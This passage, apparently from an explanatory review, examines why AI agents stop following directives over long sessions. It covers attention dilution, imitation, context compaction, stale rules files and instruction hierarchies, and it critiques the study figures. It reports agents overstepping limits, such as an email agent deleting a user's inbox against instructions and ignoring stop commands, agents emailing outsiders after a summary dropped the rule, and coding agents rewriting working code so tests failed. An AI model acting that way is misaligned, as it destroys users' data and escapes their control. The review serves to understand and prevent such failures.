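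Their remedy, split-softmax, raises the prompt's share from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. It multiplies the weight of each system-prompt token by π^k / π and the weight of every other token by (1 − π^k) / (1 − π), so the weights still sum to 1. With π = 0.10 and k = 0.5, the prompt's share rises to about 0.32.

Stronger settings made Llama 2 70B follow its prompt better but score worse on a test of general knowledge. When the two methods lowered that score by similar amounts, split-softmax worked better early in the conversation and repeating the system prompt worked better later. Repetition takes up space in the context window, but anyone can do it, whereas split-softmax requires access to the model's internals.

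### Does the drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a finite level. They compared each model's token probabilities with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, which received the original goal and the same conversation. The divergence at turn t is

D_t = Σ_y q_t(y) log(q_t(y) / p_t(y))

where q_t(y) is the tested model's probability for token y, p_t(y) is the reference model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. The researchers describe how it changes with

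D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

Here g_t(D_t) is the systematic change, which depends on the current divergence D_t; η_t is a bounded random disturbance; and δ_t is the reduction caused by a reminder (zero without one). They estimated the systematic change with a straight line, a + bD_t. If b is negative, the equilibrium is D* = −a/b, where the line crosses zero.

Suppose a = 4 and b = −0.5, and ignore the noise. Starting from zero, the divergence rises to 4, 6, 7 and 7.5 as it approaches an equilibrium of 8. A single reminder that subtracts 3 points makes the next value 4.75 instead of 7.75, but its effect fades as the divergence climbs back to 6.4 and then 7.2. Subtracting 3 points with a reminder at every turn would lower the equilibrium from 8 to 2.

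Dongre and colleagues tested this in two settings. In one, models rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules, including a formal academic tone, while the user increasingly asked for an informal style. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline. Divergence fluctuated in both settings but did not keep growing. In the customer conversations, reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% in three open models, and a judge model's average rating of how well the replies fitted the customer's goal and character rose from 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

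The evidence for a pull towards equilibrium is weaker than the paper suggests. Several of the fitted slopes (b) were close to −1, the value expected if each turn varied randomly and independently around a constant level. With reminders, the slope for Llama 3.1 8B was −2.44. At that slope, each deviation would be 1.44 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction, so the model would never settle at its supposed equilibrium of 17.6. The estimated equilibrium for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the paper reports a consistent fall.

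Flat divergence also doesn't establish that a model still follows its directive. If GPT-4.1 drifted in the same way as the tested model, the measure would not detect the drift. The judge's ratings without reminders were below 3, so performance can be poor even when it is stable.

### Reminders against persona drift

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) found that drift did not level off within 28 turns. In the study, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B played students with high or moderate levels of ADHD symptoms telling a friend about their school day. Without seeing the persona, all four models rated each block of four turns on an 18-item observer questionnaire. Their average score could range from 0 to 54.

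The study compared six conditions, with 200 conversations in each. The harness either repeated the full persona or added a two-sentence reminder to keep to it. It did this either after turns 8, 16 and 24 or whenever the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value. In another condition, a monitor model identified symptoms that had become too weak or too strong and wrote a specific instruction of two to four sentences. Each message stayed in the context for only one reply.

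| Intervention | Average score, turns 1–4 | Average score, turns 25–28 | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, when the score moved | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, when the score moved | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, when the score moved | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

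Waiting for the score to move before intervening had no detectable overall advantage over a fixed schedule and did not reduce the number of reminders. Repeating the full persona worked slightly better than the short reminder. The specific instruction did best by a wide margin, but the 87% figure covers only the decline after turn 8, when the interventions could begin to work. Over the whole conversation, the average score still fell by 29%. The monitor also based its instructions on the same 18 items that determined the score, so it may have improved the score more than the portrayal.

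The effect of a reminder faded quickly. On the fixed schedule, the average score rose by 0.8 points over intervals when the harness repeated the persona and fell by 5.2 over the others, although those others include the steep drop at the start. The last scheduled reminder came just before the final four turns, so the final scores in the table show the fixed schedules at their best.

As in the experiment by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, scores might have fallen partly because the conversation gave the persona fewer chances to show. Leins and colleagues used no human raters, so they could not check whether people would see the same decline.

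### Prohibitions and requirements

Results are easier to interpret when the instruction is an exact rule. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 instructions that a program can check, such as replying in bullet points or avoiding a certain word. One test used conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns built from trivia questions. Every reply followed the instruction until five turns before the end, where the researchers inserted a reply that broke it. The model then wrote the remaining replies. Gemma 2 27B complied on the final question in 74% of the 10-turn conversations, 34% of the 25-turn ones and 32% of the 50-turn ones. The older Gemma 7B's compliance did not decline, staying between 55% and 58%.

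*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) claims that prohibitions fade while requirements persist. In the experiment, an agent investigated a simulated software fault. At turn 2 it read a policy file with three requirements and five prohibitions, all about the form of its replies. After some generic requests to continue, the user asked for a full report, and a program checked the report against the eight rules. The table gives compliance when the user asked for the report at turn 5 and at turn 25, with 30 trials each.

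| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
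| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| Never use "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

The figures do not support such a general claim. Most of the fading was in compliance with the ban on bullet points and, in Mistral, the ban on code blocks. Compliance with the other prohibitions hardly changed, and Qwen often left out the audit tag even at turn 5. The bullet-point rule was also partly a requirement, since its full text was "Use numbered lists only; never bullet points." A fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, followed all eight rules at both turns. Gamage tested twelve models but recorded results for individual rules in only these four.

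Robinette and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. In the test just described, Gemma 2 27B's compliance with style instructions, which were all requirements, fell from 84% at 10 turns to 2% at 50. Its compliance with security and alignment instructions, nearly all of them prohibitions, fell only from 65% to 58%, though some replies comply only because they didn't need the forbidden word. How strongly a rule conflicts with the model's default behaviour may predict fading better than whether the rule is a requirement or a prohibition. For example, a long technical report gives the model much more reason to use bullet points than to use the word "however".

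### Attention, imitation and accommodation

Besides diluted attention, a model might drift because it imitates its own earlier replies, so that each slip becomes an example for later ones. It might also adopt the user's manner or wishes. All three causes could produce the same downward curve, so telling them apart requires experiments that change one at a time.

Robinette and colleagues tested imitation directly. They rewrote all the earlier replies in a conversation to either follow or break the instruction, and compared these with unaltered replies. All four models complied most when the earlier replies had followed the instruction and least when they had broken it. This made more difference than whether the instruction appeared once or in every user message. The two smaller models even followed an instruction they had never been given if the earlier replies followed it. The users' questions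 came from the same collection in every version, so accommodation cannot explain these differences.

But imitation cannot fully explain Gemma 2 27B's decline in the test with one inserted violation. Compliance was much lower in the 25-turn conversations than in the 10-turn ones, even though the longer ones had 19 compliant replies before the violation and the shorter ones had only 4. The remedies tested on the same conversations also suggest that distance from the instruction matters.

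| Remedy (Gemma 2 27B) | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 34% | 32% |
| Rewrite replies that broke the instruction | 76% | 41% | 40% |
| Repeat the instruction after a violation | 79% | 78% | 76% |
| Process the instruction through separate attention | 84% | 85% | 81% |

Removing the bad examples helped only a little in long conversations, but repeating the instruction or giving it its own share of attention restored compliance. This is good evidence for diluted attention in this model. In Gemma 7B, rewriting worked about as well as repeating, and separate attention lowered average compliance from 57% to 41%, mainly because the model often declined to answer. The relative effects of dilution and imitation therefore seem to differ between models.

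Dilution also depends on more than the amount of text. Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools to some conversations, which generally increased violations. Gamage also tested neutral descriptions of at least the same length in two models. They accounted for 38% of the increase in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B, so most of the increase in these models came from what the added text was about. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), models largely kept to a 300-word limit when they received all the documents for a summary in one message, but often exceeded it when the same documents arrived over several turns.

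Gamage attributes the fading to attention but acknowledges that the experiment could not rule out imitation. A model told to include a phrase such as "STATUS:" can copy it from its earlier compliant replies, but a model told to avoid bullet points has nothing comparable to copy. Once the model has used bullet points, they remain in its context as an example. Gamage suggests repeating the test with an artificial history in which every earlier reply follows the directive.

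There is less evidence for accommodation. Llama 2 gradually adopted the other chatbot's prompt, which is consistent with accommodation, but it may have been copying the style of the surrounding text. Leins and colleagues suggest that a trained tendency to agree with users may make models break character, but they did not test this. Compliance can also fall without any pressure from a user. It fell in Robinette and colleagues' study, which used unrelated trivia questions, and McMillan's coding agents marked fewer functions as each session went on, even though it contained only one user message.

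Repeating a directive helps whether it loses force through dilution or imitation, but does not guarantee compliance. In an example from *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (2026), a model had to begin every reply with the letter r. A system that kept the instruction prominent in each input failed to follow it at turn 4 but did follow it at turn 10, when an ordinary system did not.

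Some recent models still drift, as the persona experiment with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 shows, but others barely drift when the rule is exact. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule in only 2 of 363 trials, even with the extra tool descriptions and up to 25 turns. None of these experiments tested a ban on a consequential action such as emailing outsiders. Gamage argues that we should expect such bans to fade as the ban on bullet points did, but says this is untested and names a rule against revealing access keys as the next one to test.

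## What survives when a conversation is summarised or a new session begins?

When a harness replaces a long conversation with a summary, a directive in a protected system prompt stays in the context, but one that a user typed into the chat stays only if the summary includes it. In published tests, summaries kept anywhere from under a fifth to over four fifths of these typed directives. A new session starts with no conversation, so a directive can reach it only from a system prompt, a saved setting or a file, and it will arrive even if it is out of date.

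### How compaction works

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual procedure for summarising a long session. After each of the model's turns, the harness checks whether the number of tokens in the context has reached a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the most the model can read. If it has, the harness adds a message asking the model to summarise its work. It then starts a fresh context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The old history is discarded, so the model can no longer read anything in it that the summary left out.

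Some harnesses also keep the latest turns or the current files word for word. Some replace old tool results with a placeholder, which frees space without removing anything the user wrote. Others write no summary and drop the oldest messages, which is the worst method for a directive given at the start.

A directive is usually safest in the system prompt. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports that Microsoft's Agent Framework preserves system messages during compaction. The harness in Salle and colleagues' experiments did the same. A directive in a rules file is less certain to survive. Xu and Wu show that Claude Code and Codex CLI deliver their rules files in a user message, so a harness that protected only the system prompt would summarise the file along with the chat, unless it read the file from disk again. Claude Code restores some files after compaction. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (Saha,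 2026), the experimenter had to delete a file to stop the harness from bringing its contents back. A firm can find out what its own harness does by comparing the context just before and after a compaction.

### A rule that disappears during a session

Chen tested nine rules, one almost identical to the wholesale firm's email directive. In each simulated session, the agent received a rule in the conversation, did some harmless work, and then got a request that would normally lead it to break the rule, such as emailing a contract to an outside lawyer. A program checked the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect. Each model was tested in 27 sessions per condition, three for each rule.

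| Model | Violations with no rule | Rule in the full context | Rule, then compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

The 30% has to be compared with the 47% for agents that had never received the rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, propose a measure that allows for this, called effective retention:

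ER = (c_comp − c_none) / (c_max − c_none)

Here c_comp is the compliance rate after compaction, c_none is the rate without the directive, and c_max is the rate when the harness adds the directive back after the summary. For Chen's seven models together, the formula gives (70 − 53) / (100 − 53), or 0.36. Compaction therefore removed almost two thirds of the rules' effect.

Chen also argues that compacting a rule can be worse than never stating it, because DeepSeek did worse after compaction than with no rule. But the difference is 16 of 27 sessions against 10 of 27, which could plausibly be due to chance.

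The evidence that deletion causes the violations is much better. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule when it could read the whole history of about 5,900 tokens. With a summary that omitted the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the rate returned to zero, so these violations came from deletion, not fading. In a separate check of 81 compacted sessions, a panel of three judge models decided that the rule had survived in 18. The agent broke the rule in none of those 18 and in 40% of the other 63.

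Five of the nine rules were specific to an organisation, such as the email rule or a $100 spending limit. The other four were safety norms that models often respect without instruction, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for the organisation's rules (62 for the email rule) but by only 6 for the safety norms. The smaller increase doesn't show that summaries preserved the safety norms better, because an agent that would refuse to disclose the number anyway will still refuse after a summary drops the rule.

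The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule appeared. Using three models and the five organisational rules, Chen found that compaction raised violations by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry, 33 when it came from a tool, and not at all when it was in the system message. The last result is almost true by definition, because the harness did not compact the system message, but it is still the most useful one for the firm, which can put its directive there.

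### The model that writes the summary

A harness can use one model to write the summary and another to continue the work. Chen tried every combination of three models, with 15 sessions each, and recorded how often the agent broke an organisational rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek continues | GLM continues | Claude continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
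| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's apparent reliability came mostly from its own summaries, since it broke the rules in 53% of sessions when it worked from DeepSeek's. Chen concludes that violations follow the summariser and not the agent, but this overstates the result. The summariser matters more, but the agent matters too. Averaged across the table, the violation rate ranges from 9% to 60% depending on which model wrote the summary, and from 29% to 55% depending on which model continued from it.

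The summaries in these experiments were very short. When Chen lowered the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. The rules were about 47 tokens long, so a 15-word summary could not hold one in full. By comparison, *CompAct-Bench* (2026) allows a tenth of the original length, or 10,000 tokens for a 100,000-token history, and keeps the system prompt and the opening of the task word for word.

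The 30% figure is therefore not a forecast for ordinary use, but the problem also occurs outside Chen's own harness. With the summarising component of LangMem, an existing software library, violations reached 95% for DeepSeek and 70% for GLM, in 20 sessions each. AutoGen's buffer, which keeps only recent messages, dropped the rule every time, and DeepSeek then broke it in all 20 sessions. Violations increased with repeated compaction, rising to 78% after four rounds.

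### What summaries leave out of real sessions

Salle and colleagues examined 44 real sessions between programmers and Claude Code that included at least one compaction. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before the compaction, and a judge model to decide whether the next summary kept each one. The summaries kept 81% of the constraints, or about 75% according to a judge from another model family.

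Summaries dropped 6.2% of the requirements about what to build, 35.9% of the instructions about how to work, and 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. "Add a search box" would belong to the first group, "run the tests before each commit" to the second, and "don't touch the payment code" to the third. The email directive is closest to the third group, which was dropped about six times as often as the first.

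Salle and colleagues suggest that prohibitions are lost because a model summarises what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without them. They add that an agent can rediscover what it is building by reading its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the chat. The second point explains why a lost prohibition is hard to recover, but not why the summary omits it, since the judge checked only the summary for the constraints, not the files.

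The study did not track what the agents did next, so it can't show how many lost instructions led to violations. Some of those instructions may have concerned work that was already finished.

Summaries can lose constraints even when the summarisation prompt explicitly asks for them. In separate benchmark runs with such a prompt, the first summary omitted about one of the task's three rules against cheating, and the tenth omitted about two. Each summary draws on the previous one, so a rule that has been dropped rarely comes back. The benchmark scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly depended on how early and often compaction happened, so a firm that checked only whether its agents finished their work could easily miss the lost rules.

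### Why the retention rates differ

Two other studies found much larger losses. Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, collected the instruction texts of 20 agents from public repositories and told models to halve their length while keeping every safety rule word for word. Sonnet 4.6, used through Claude Code's compaction command, kept 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five.

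Wang and colleagues built a test suite called ConPACT from long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions. They added one directive to each history, compacted it, and had a judge model look for the directive in the result. On average, the compactors kept 17% of the directives.

| Material | Limit on the shortened text | Directives kept |
|---|---|---|
| Real coding sessions (Salle) | Whatever Claude Code allowed | 81% |
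| Simulated sessions (Chen) | 300 words; 15 words | 88%; 23% |
| Agents' instruction texts (Zerhoudi) | Half the length, once; five times | 53%; 10% |
| Histories of at least 100,000 tokens (Wang) | Whatever the compactor produced | 17% |

Much of the variation comes from how much each test compressed the text. Wang and colleagues' summaries were about the same length whether the history had 10,000 tokens or 100,000. Retention reached about 90% for the shorter tool-using histories and fell as they grew, because the summary had to fit the directive and up to ten times as much other material into the same space. The five rounds in the study by Zerhoudi and colleagues compressed the text even more, since halving a text five times leaves about 3% of it.

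The studies also counted different things. Wang and colleagues counted only instructions about how to carry out the task, while about 36% of the constraints in the real coding sessions were requirements for the product. Without those requirements, the retention rate in the coding sessions falls from 81% to about 74%. Zerhoudi and colleagues truncated outputs that exceeded the limit before scoring them, so a rule near the end of an overlong summary counted as lost, although a more lenient harness might have kept it.

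ConPACT's directives were also somewhat artificial. There is little reason for a summary of dozens of joined chats to mention an instruction that appeared once near the beginning, and retention in the chat histories averaged only 1.1% across one group of compactors. This explains only part of the gap, because in 126 cases where the constraint came from a real bug report or feature request, no compactor kept more than 28.6%. The choice of models also matters, since most of those tested were fairly small open ones. GPT-5.4 mini did better overall, but its retention ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the material and the summarisation prompt.

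Despite these differences, instructions about how to work are among the most likely to disappear in both ConPACT and the real sessions. In ConPACT's tool-using sessions, introducing the directive with "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9% to 22% with one summarisation prompt and from 24% to 38% with another. Directives placed later in the history also usually survived more often. These gains are worthwhile, but a user who relied on emphasis alone would still lose most directives.

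### Putting the directive back

A harness can avoid the problem by storing the directive outside the summary. In Chen's method, constraint pinning, the harness copies each rule into a protected store and inserts it word for word after every compaction. It also checks that the new context still contains the rule. This reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens each time, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

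Pinning did not make the agents refuse legitimate requests. They completed 99% of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague, when the rule was pinned, and 90% when it was in an ordinary, uncompacted conversation.

The harness first has to identify which sentences are directives. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads only the user's messages and lists any directives it finds. The list contained 90% to 95% of the directives. When the harness appended it to the summary, compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Each test question had two possible answers, so 54% was close to chance.

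A rule is harder to recognise when it looks like a statement of fact. Zerhoudi and colleagues wrote 50 safety rules in four grammatical forms. GPT-5.4 mini recognised all of them as rules when they were commands, conditions or passive sentences, but only 62% when they were plain statements such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". An extractor might likewise file the wholesale firm's rule "the haulage subsidiary is part of the company" as background information. "Treat the haulage subsidiary as part of the company" is probably safer.

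### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of an email agent she was running with OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. In a post on X, quoted in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026), she described telling the agent to confirm before acting and then watching it "speedrun deleting" her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. She said she had made a "rookie mistake" by trusting the agent with her full inbox after testing it on a small one.

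TechBriefly (2026) reports Summer Yue's instruction to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't action until I tell you to", and says more than 200 emails were deleted. The AI Incident Database's record, *Summer Yue*, describes only an attempt to delete emails.

The cause is less certain. According to Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Yue believes the size of the real inbox triggered compaction. Her explanation is plausible and fits the agent's weeks of good behaviour on the small inbox.

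TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, an opinion piece by an employee of an AI vendor, treats this explanation as established. But it also reports that when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it said yes. That answer is weak evidence, since models often describe their own behaviour inaccurately and her question may have reminded the agent of the instruction. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her stop commands, which she sent after the deletions began. A log of the context from just before the first deletion would show whether the instruction was still there.

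Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction can produce this kind of failure. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b a large inbox and a similar instruction, compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and then sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards.

The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the summary had lost the instruction (37%), and in 2 of the 25 in which the instruction survived (8%). So compaction can cause such an incident, though most agents that lost the instruction did not delete any emails.

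Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, a weaker result than Chen's zero. One likely reason is that a summary can change the task as well as drop the instruction. In a session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the job as deleting promotional emails and spam, an error that repeating the instruction would not correct.

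### Files that outlast the session

A new session depends on stored directives. Saha compared facts kept in a separate store with facts stated only in the conversation, over many compactions, in which a summary replaces earlier conversation. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 received ten invented facts once, such as a deadline and a code, and then spent a long session auditing files. The facts disappeared at the first summary and were missing from 106 of the 108 summaries. In another run, the harness inserted the same facts from a separate store, and they reached the model after all 138 compactions.

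Saha was testing his own tool. The facts were also not directives, so the result shows only that the text arrived, not that an agent would obey a directive. In another of his runs, a coding agent had four relevant notes in a memory tool and instructions to use it, but did not open the tool once in 114 turns. This suggests that storing a text is not enough, so the firm should have the harness load the email directive automatically.

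A harness that loads directives automatically also loads outdated ones. Xu and Wu cite a survey of 441 company repositories in which developers had never modified 73.8% of AI configuration files after first saving them. Many of those files may still be accurate, but in another survey, a program found references to missing code in the instruction files of 23% of 356 public repositories. Active projects can have outdated directives too. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a tool for building web pages, one of its skill files for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days.

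The agents in Xu and Wu's experiment mostly followed outdated files, sometimes even after noticing that the files conflicted with the existing code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and usually followed the file anyway. Codex CLI mentioned it in only two of its 80 runs. In 20 runs, Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the outdated file, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of them.

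Xu and Wu added a sentence to the user's own file that gave the existing code priority, and this stopped the rewriting entirely. In all 160 runs with the sentence, both agents also reported the disagreements they found, which gives a team a list of lines to correct. Every run passed its tests.

This remedy works because the agent can compare the file with the code, but there may be nothing to compare an outdated prohibition with. If the wholesale firm decides to let its agents email invoices to customers, an old note that forbids outside email will look as valid as before, and an agent that obeys it will never produce evidence that it is wrong.

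Nakayashiki (2026) tested a similar situation in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*. Six models each received six one-line memories from earlier work at a fictional company and could look up the source records for two of them. One memory prohibited a type of discount, but a later record had withdrawn the prohibition. The models looked up that memory's source in only about a fifth of the runs, and 77% of their decisions followed the withdrawn prohibition. When the experimenter replaced one of their two choices with the right record, they followed the current policy in 145 of 150 runs, compared with 34 when they chose both records themselves.

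The models therefore readily accepted a correction once they saw it, but they usually used their two checks on other memories. When Nakayashiki removed the prohibition from the same memory, the models looked it up in 67% of runs, so they seem to have been less likely to check a memory that stated a firm limit.

In a related test, a one-sentence instruction to prefer checking memories that limit a possible action raised the share of correct decisions by 89 percentage points. Showing the date of the latest record beside each memory had no clear effect on what the models checked. The scenario was artificial and allowed only two checks. With four checks, the models looked up the prohibition in 88.7% of runs without any extra instruction.

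## When do the model's defaults or higher-ranking instructions prevail?

A higher-ranking instruction is supposed to prevail over a directive that conflicts with it, and the model's developer decides the ranking. A permitted directive is mostly supposed to override the model's defaults, but the defaults often prevail anyway. In a 2026 test of coding agents, models broke more than a quarter of the rules that opposed their usual behaviour.

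Some overrides are therefore intended and others are failures. If a user's custom instructions tell a chatbot to help with anything, including making a bomb, the chatbot is meant to disregard them, and better wording shouldn't change that. If the wholesale firm tells its agent never to send email outside the company, and the agent emails a customer even though no higher-ranking instruction called for it, the directive has failed, and better wording or positioning might help.

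### What developers reserve for themselves

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. It gives every instruction one of five levels of authority.

| Level | Who supplies the instructions | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec or a system message | Root |
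| Developer | The firm that builds on the model; OpenAI adds some defaults | Root and system; the firm can change the defaults |
| User | The person using the product; OpenAI adds some defaults | Any higher level; users can change the defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as defaults | Firms and users, even by implication |

Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. Users can override a guideline without mentioning it. For example, someone who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. In a 2026 article about the Model Spec, OpenAI writes that the model should generally agree to roast a user who asks for it, despite a low-ranking policy against abuse, but that a fixed safety rule should block a request for help with a bomb.

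These levels come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe revisions in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the levels.

Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude’s Constitution*. In announcing it, Anthropic said it wants Claude to understand the reasons for its guidance and apply broad principles, because specific rules can work badly in situations nobody anticipated. Anthropic keeps fixed rules, which it calls "hard constraints", for some high-stakes behaviours that Claude should never engage in.

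Following a ban on outside email wouldn't violate any of Claude's hard constraints, so those constraints should not override the ban. But a model that applies principles may make exceptions that its instructions don't mention. Suppose a customer writes to the wholesale firm that a delivered drum of cleaning fluid is leaking, and Claude replies with safety advice despite the ban. Anthropic might consider this good judgment, even though the firm might consider it a failure. It is harder to tell intended overrides from unintended ones when the developer relies on the model's judgment than when it publishes a ranking of instructions.

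### The same directive can have different ranks

Under OpenAI's scheme, a directive's rank depends on where the harness puts it. The system prompt that a firm writes for its own chatbot counts as a developer instruction, because OpenAI reserves the system level for itself. If that prompt contains the email directive and a user asks the chatbot to email a supplier, the model should follow the directive.

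The result changes if the directive arrives in a user message. When two instructions of the same rank conflict, OpenAI wants the model to follow the later one. Xu and Wu found that Codex CLI delivers AGENTS.md in a user message, so a programmer who later types "email this log to the supplier" would, on an ordinary reading of the Model Spec, override the firm's rule. Someone reading the session log would see a broken directive, even though the model had followed the ranking correctly.

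A rules file ranks even lower if the agent opens it with a tool instead of the harness loading it, because the text is then a tool result, which has no authority by default. OpenAI's October 2025 revision softened this by saying that models may in some cases treat relevant tool results as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intentions and avoids unintended side effects. The agent then has to decide whether the file has authority.

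A firm that wants its directive to outrank its staff's requests should therefore put it in a developer message. Even then, models may not always follow the intended ranking, because OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### Rules that oppose a model's habits

To separate obedience from habit, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, tested whether coding agents follow rules that go against their defaults.

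They collected 642 rules, partly from a survey of public software projects, and built 60 coding jobs, such as fixing a fault in a server program or updating part of a web page. Each job had several user messages and came with 25 to 35 rules, spread over the system prompt, tool descriptions, skill descriptions, project files and user messages. Between 10 and 27 of these rules could be scored, because the job gave the agent no occasion to follow or break the rest. Twelve models each did every job three times, making 2,160 runs.

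To find the defaults, the researchers gave tasks to nine models with the rule under study withheld. If at least five behaved in a way that matched the rule, the rule agreed with the default, and if at least five went against it, they labelled it "against-prior". They then calculated each model's accuracy on against-prior rules alone:

AP-Acc(a) = Σ z(a,i,r) / N(a)

Here z(a,i,r) is 1 if model a followed rule r in job i and 0 if it broke the rule. The sum covers only against-prior rules that received a clear pass or fail, and N(a) is the number of those verdicts for model a. Ordinary accuracy is the same calculation over all the rules.

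Ordinary accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and against-prior accuracy from 66.1% to 78.6%. The table gives six of the twelve models.

| Model | All rules | Against-prior rules | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
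| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

Every model did worse on the against-prior rules (those that oppose the usual default), by 5.8 points on average. Opus 4.7 led Sonnet 4.6 by 3.4 points on all rules but by only 0.1 on the against-prior ones, so most of its advantage came from the other rules.

When a job naturally invited some explanation, two agents wrote an extra documentation file that a rule explicitly prohibited, which shows what an override by a default can look like. Rules about output had the lowest compliance of any type, at 70.9%. Agents broke 20.8% of prohibitions and upper limits and 23.8% of requirements and minimums, a much smaller difference than some research on long sessions would suggest.

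### Why the gap is modest

Part of the answer is arithmetic. About 52% of the scored verdicts concerned against-prior rules, so those rules pull down the overall accuracy with which Huang and colleagues compare them. If A is overall accuracy, P is against-prior accuracy and w is the share of verdicts that concern against-prior rules, then accuracy on the remaining rules is

(A − wP) / (1 − w)

With the averages for the twelve models (A = 77.7%, P = 72.0%, w = 0.52), this comes to about 84%. The gap between rules that oppose the default and all other rules is therefore about 12 points, twice the published figure.

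The labels also blur the comparison. Five of nine models were enough to establish a default, so up to four might have followed an "against-prior" rule unprompted. And only 44% of the against-prior verdicts rest on labels from the withheld-rule runs. Another 47% rest on labels that the researchers had assigned earlier by other means, and the origin of the remaining 9% is unknown. Among rules with a label from the withheld-rule runs, the average gap was 11.8 points. (That group contained few neutral rules, which would also widen the gap.)

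But the main reason is probably that the models usually obeyed. If a rule opposes what a model does by default, the model would seldom follow it without being told. Compliance of around 72% would then mean that the rules changed the models' behaviour most of the time. The published results don't include how often each model did the same thing without the rule, so the size of that change is unknown.

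The results also do not prove that defaults caused the extra failures. A rule that requires an unusual report format conflicts with the default, but it also takes more effort to follow, which alone could explain some of the omissions. To separate these explanations, a tester would need to compare equally difficult rules that differ only in whether the model already tends to follow them.

### How far the results depend on a model judge

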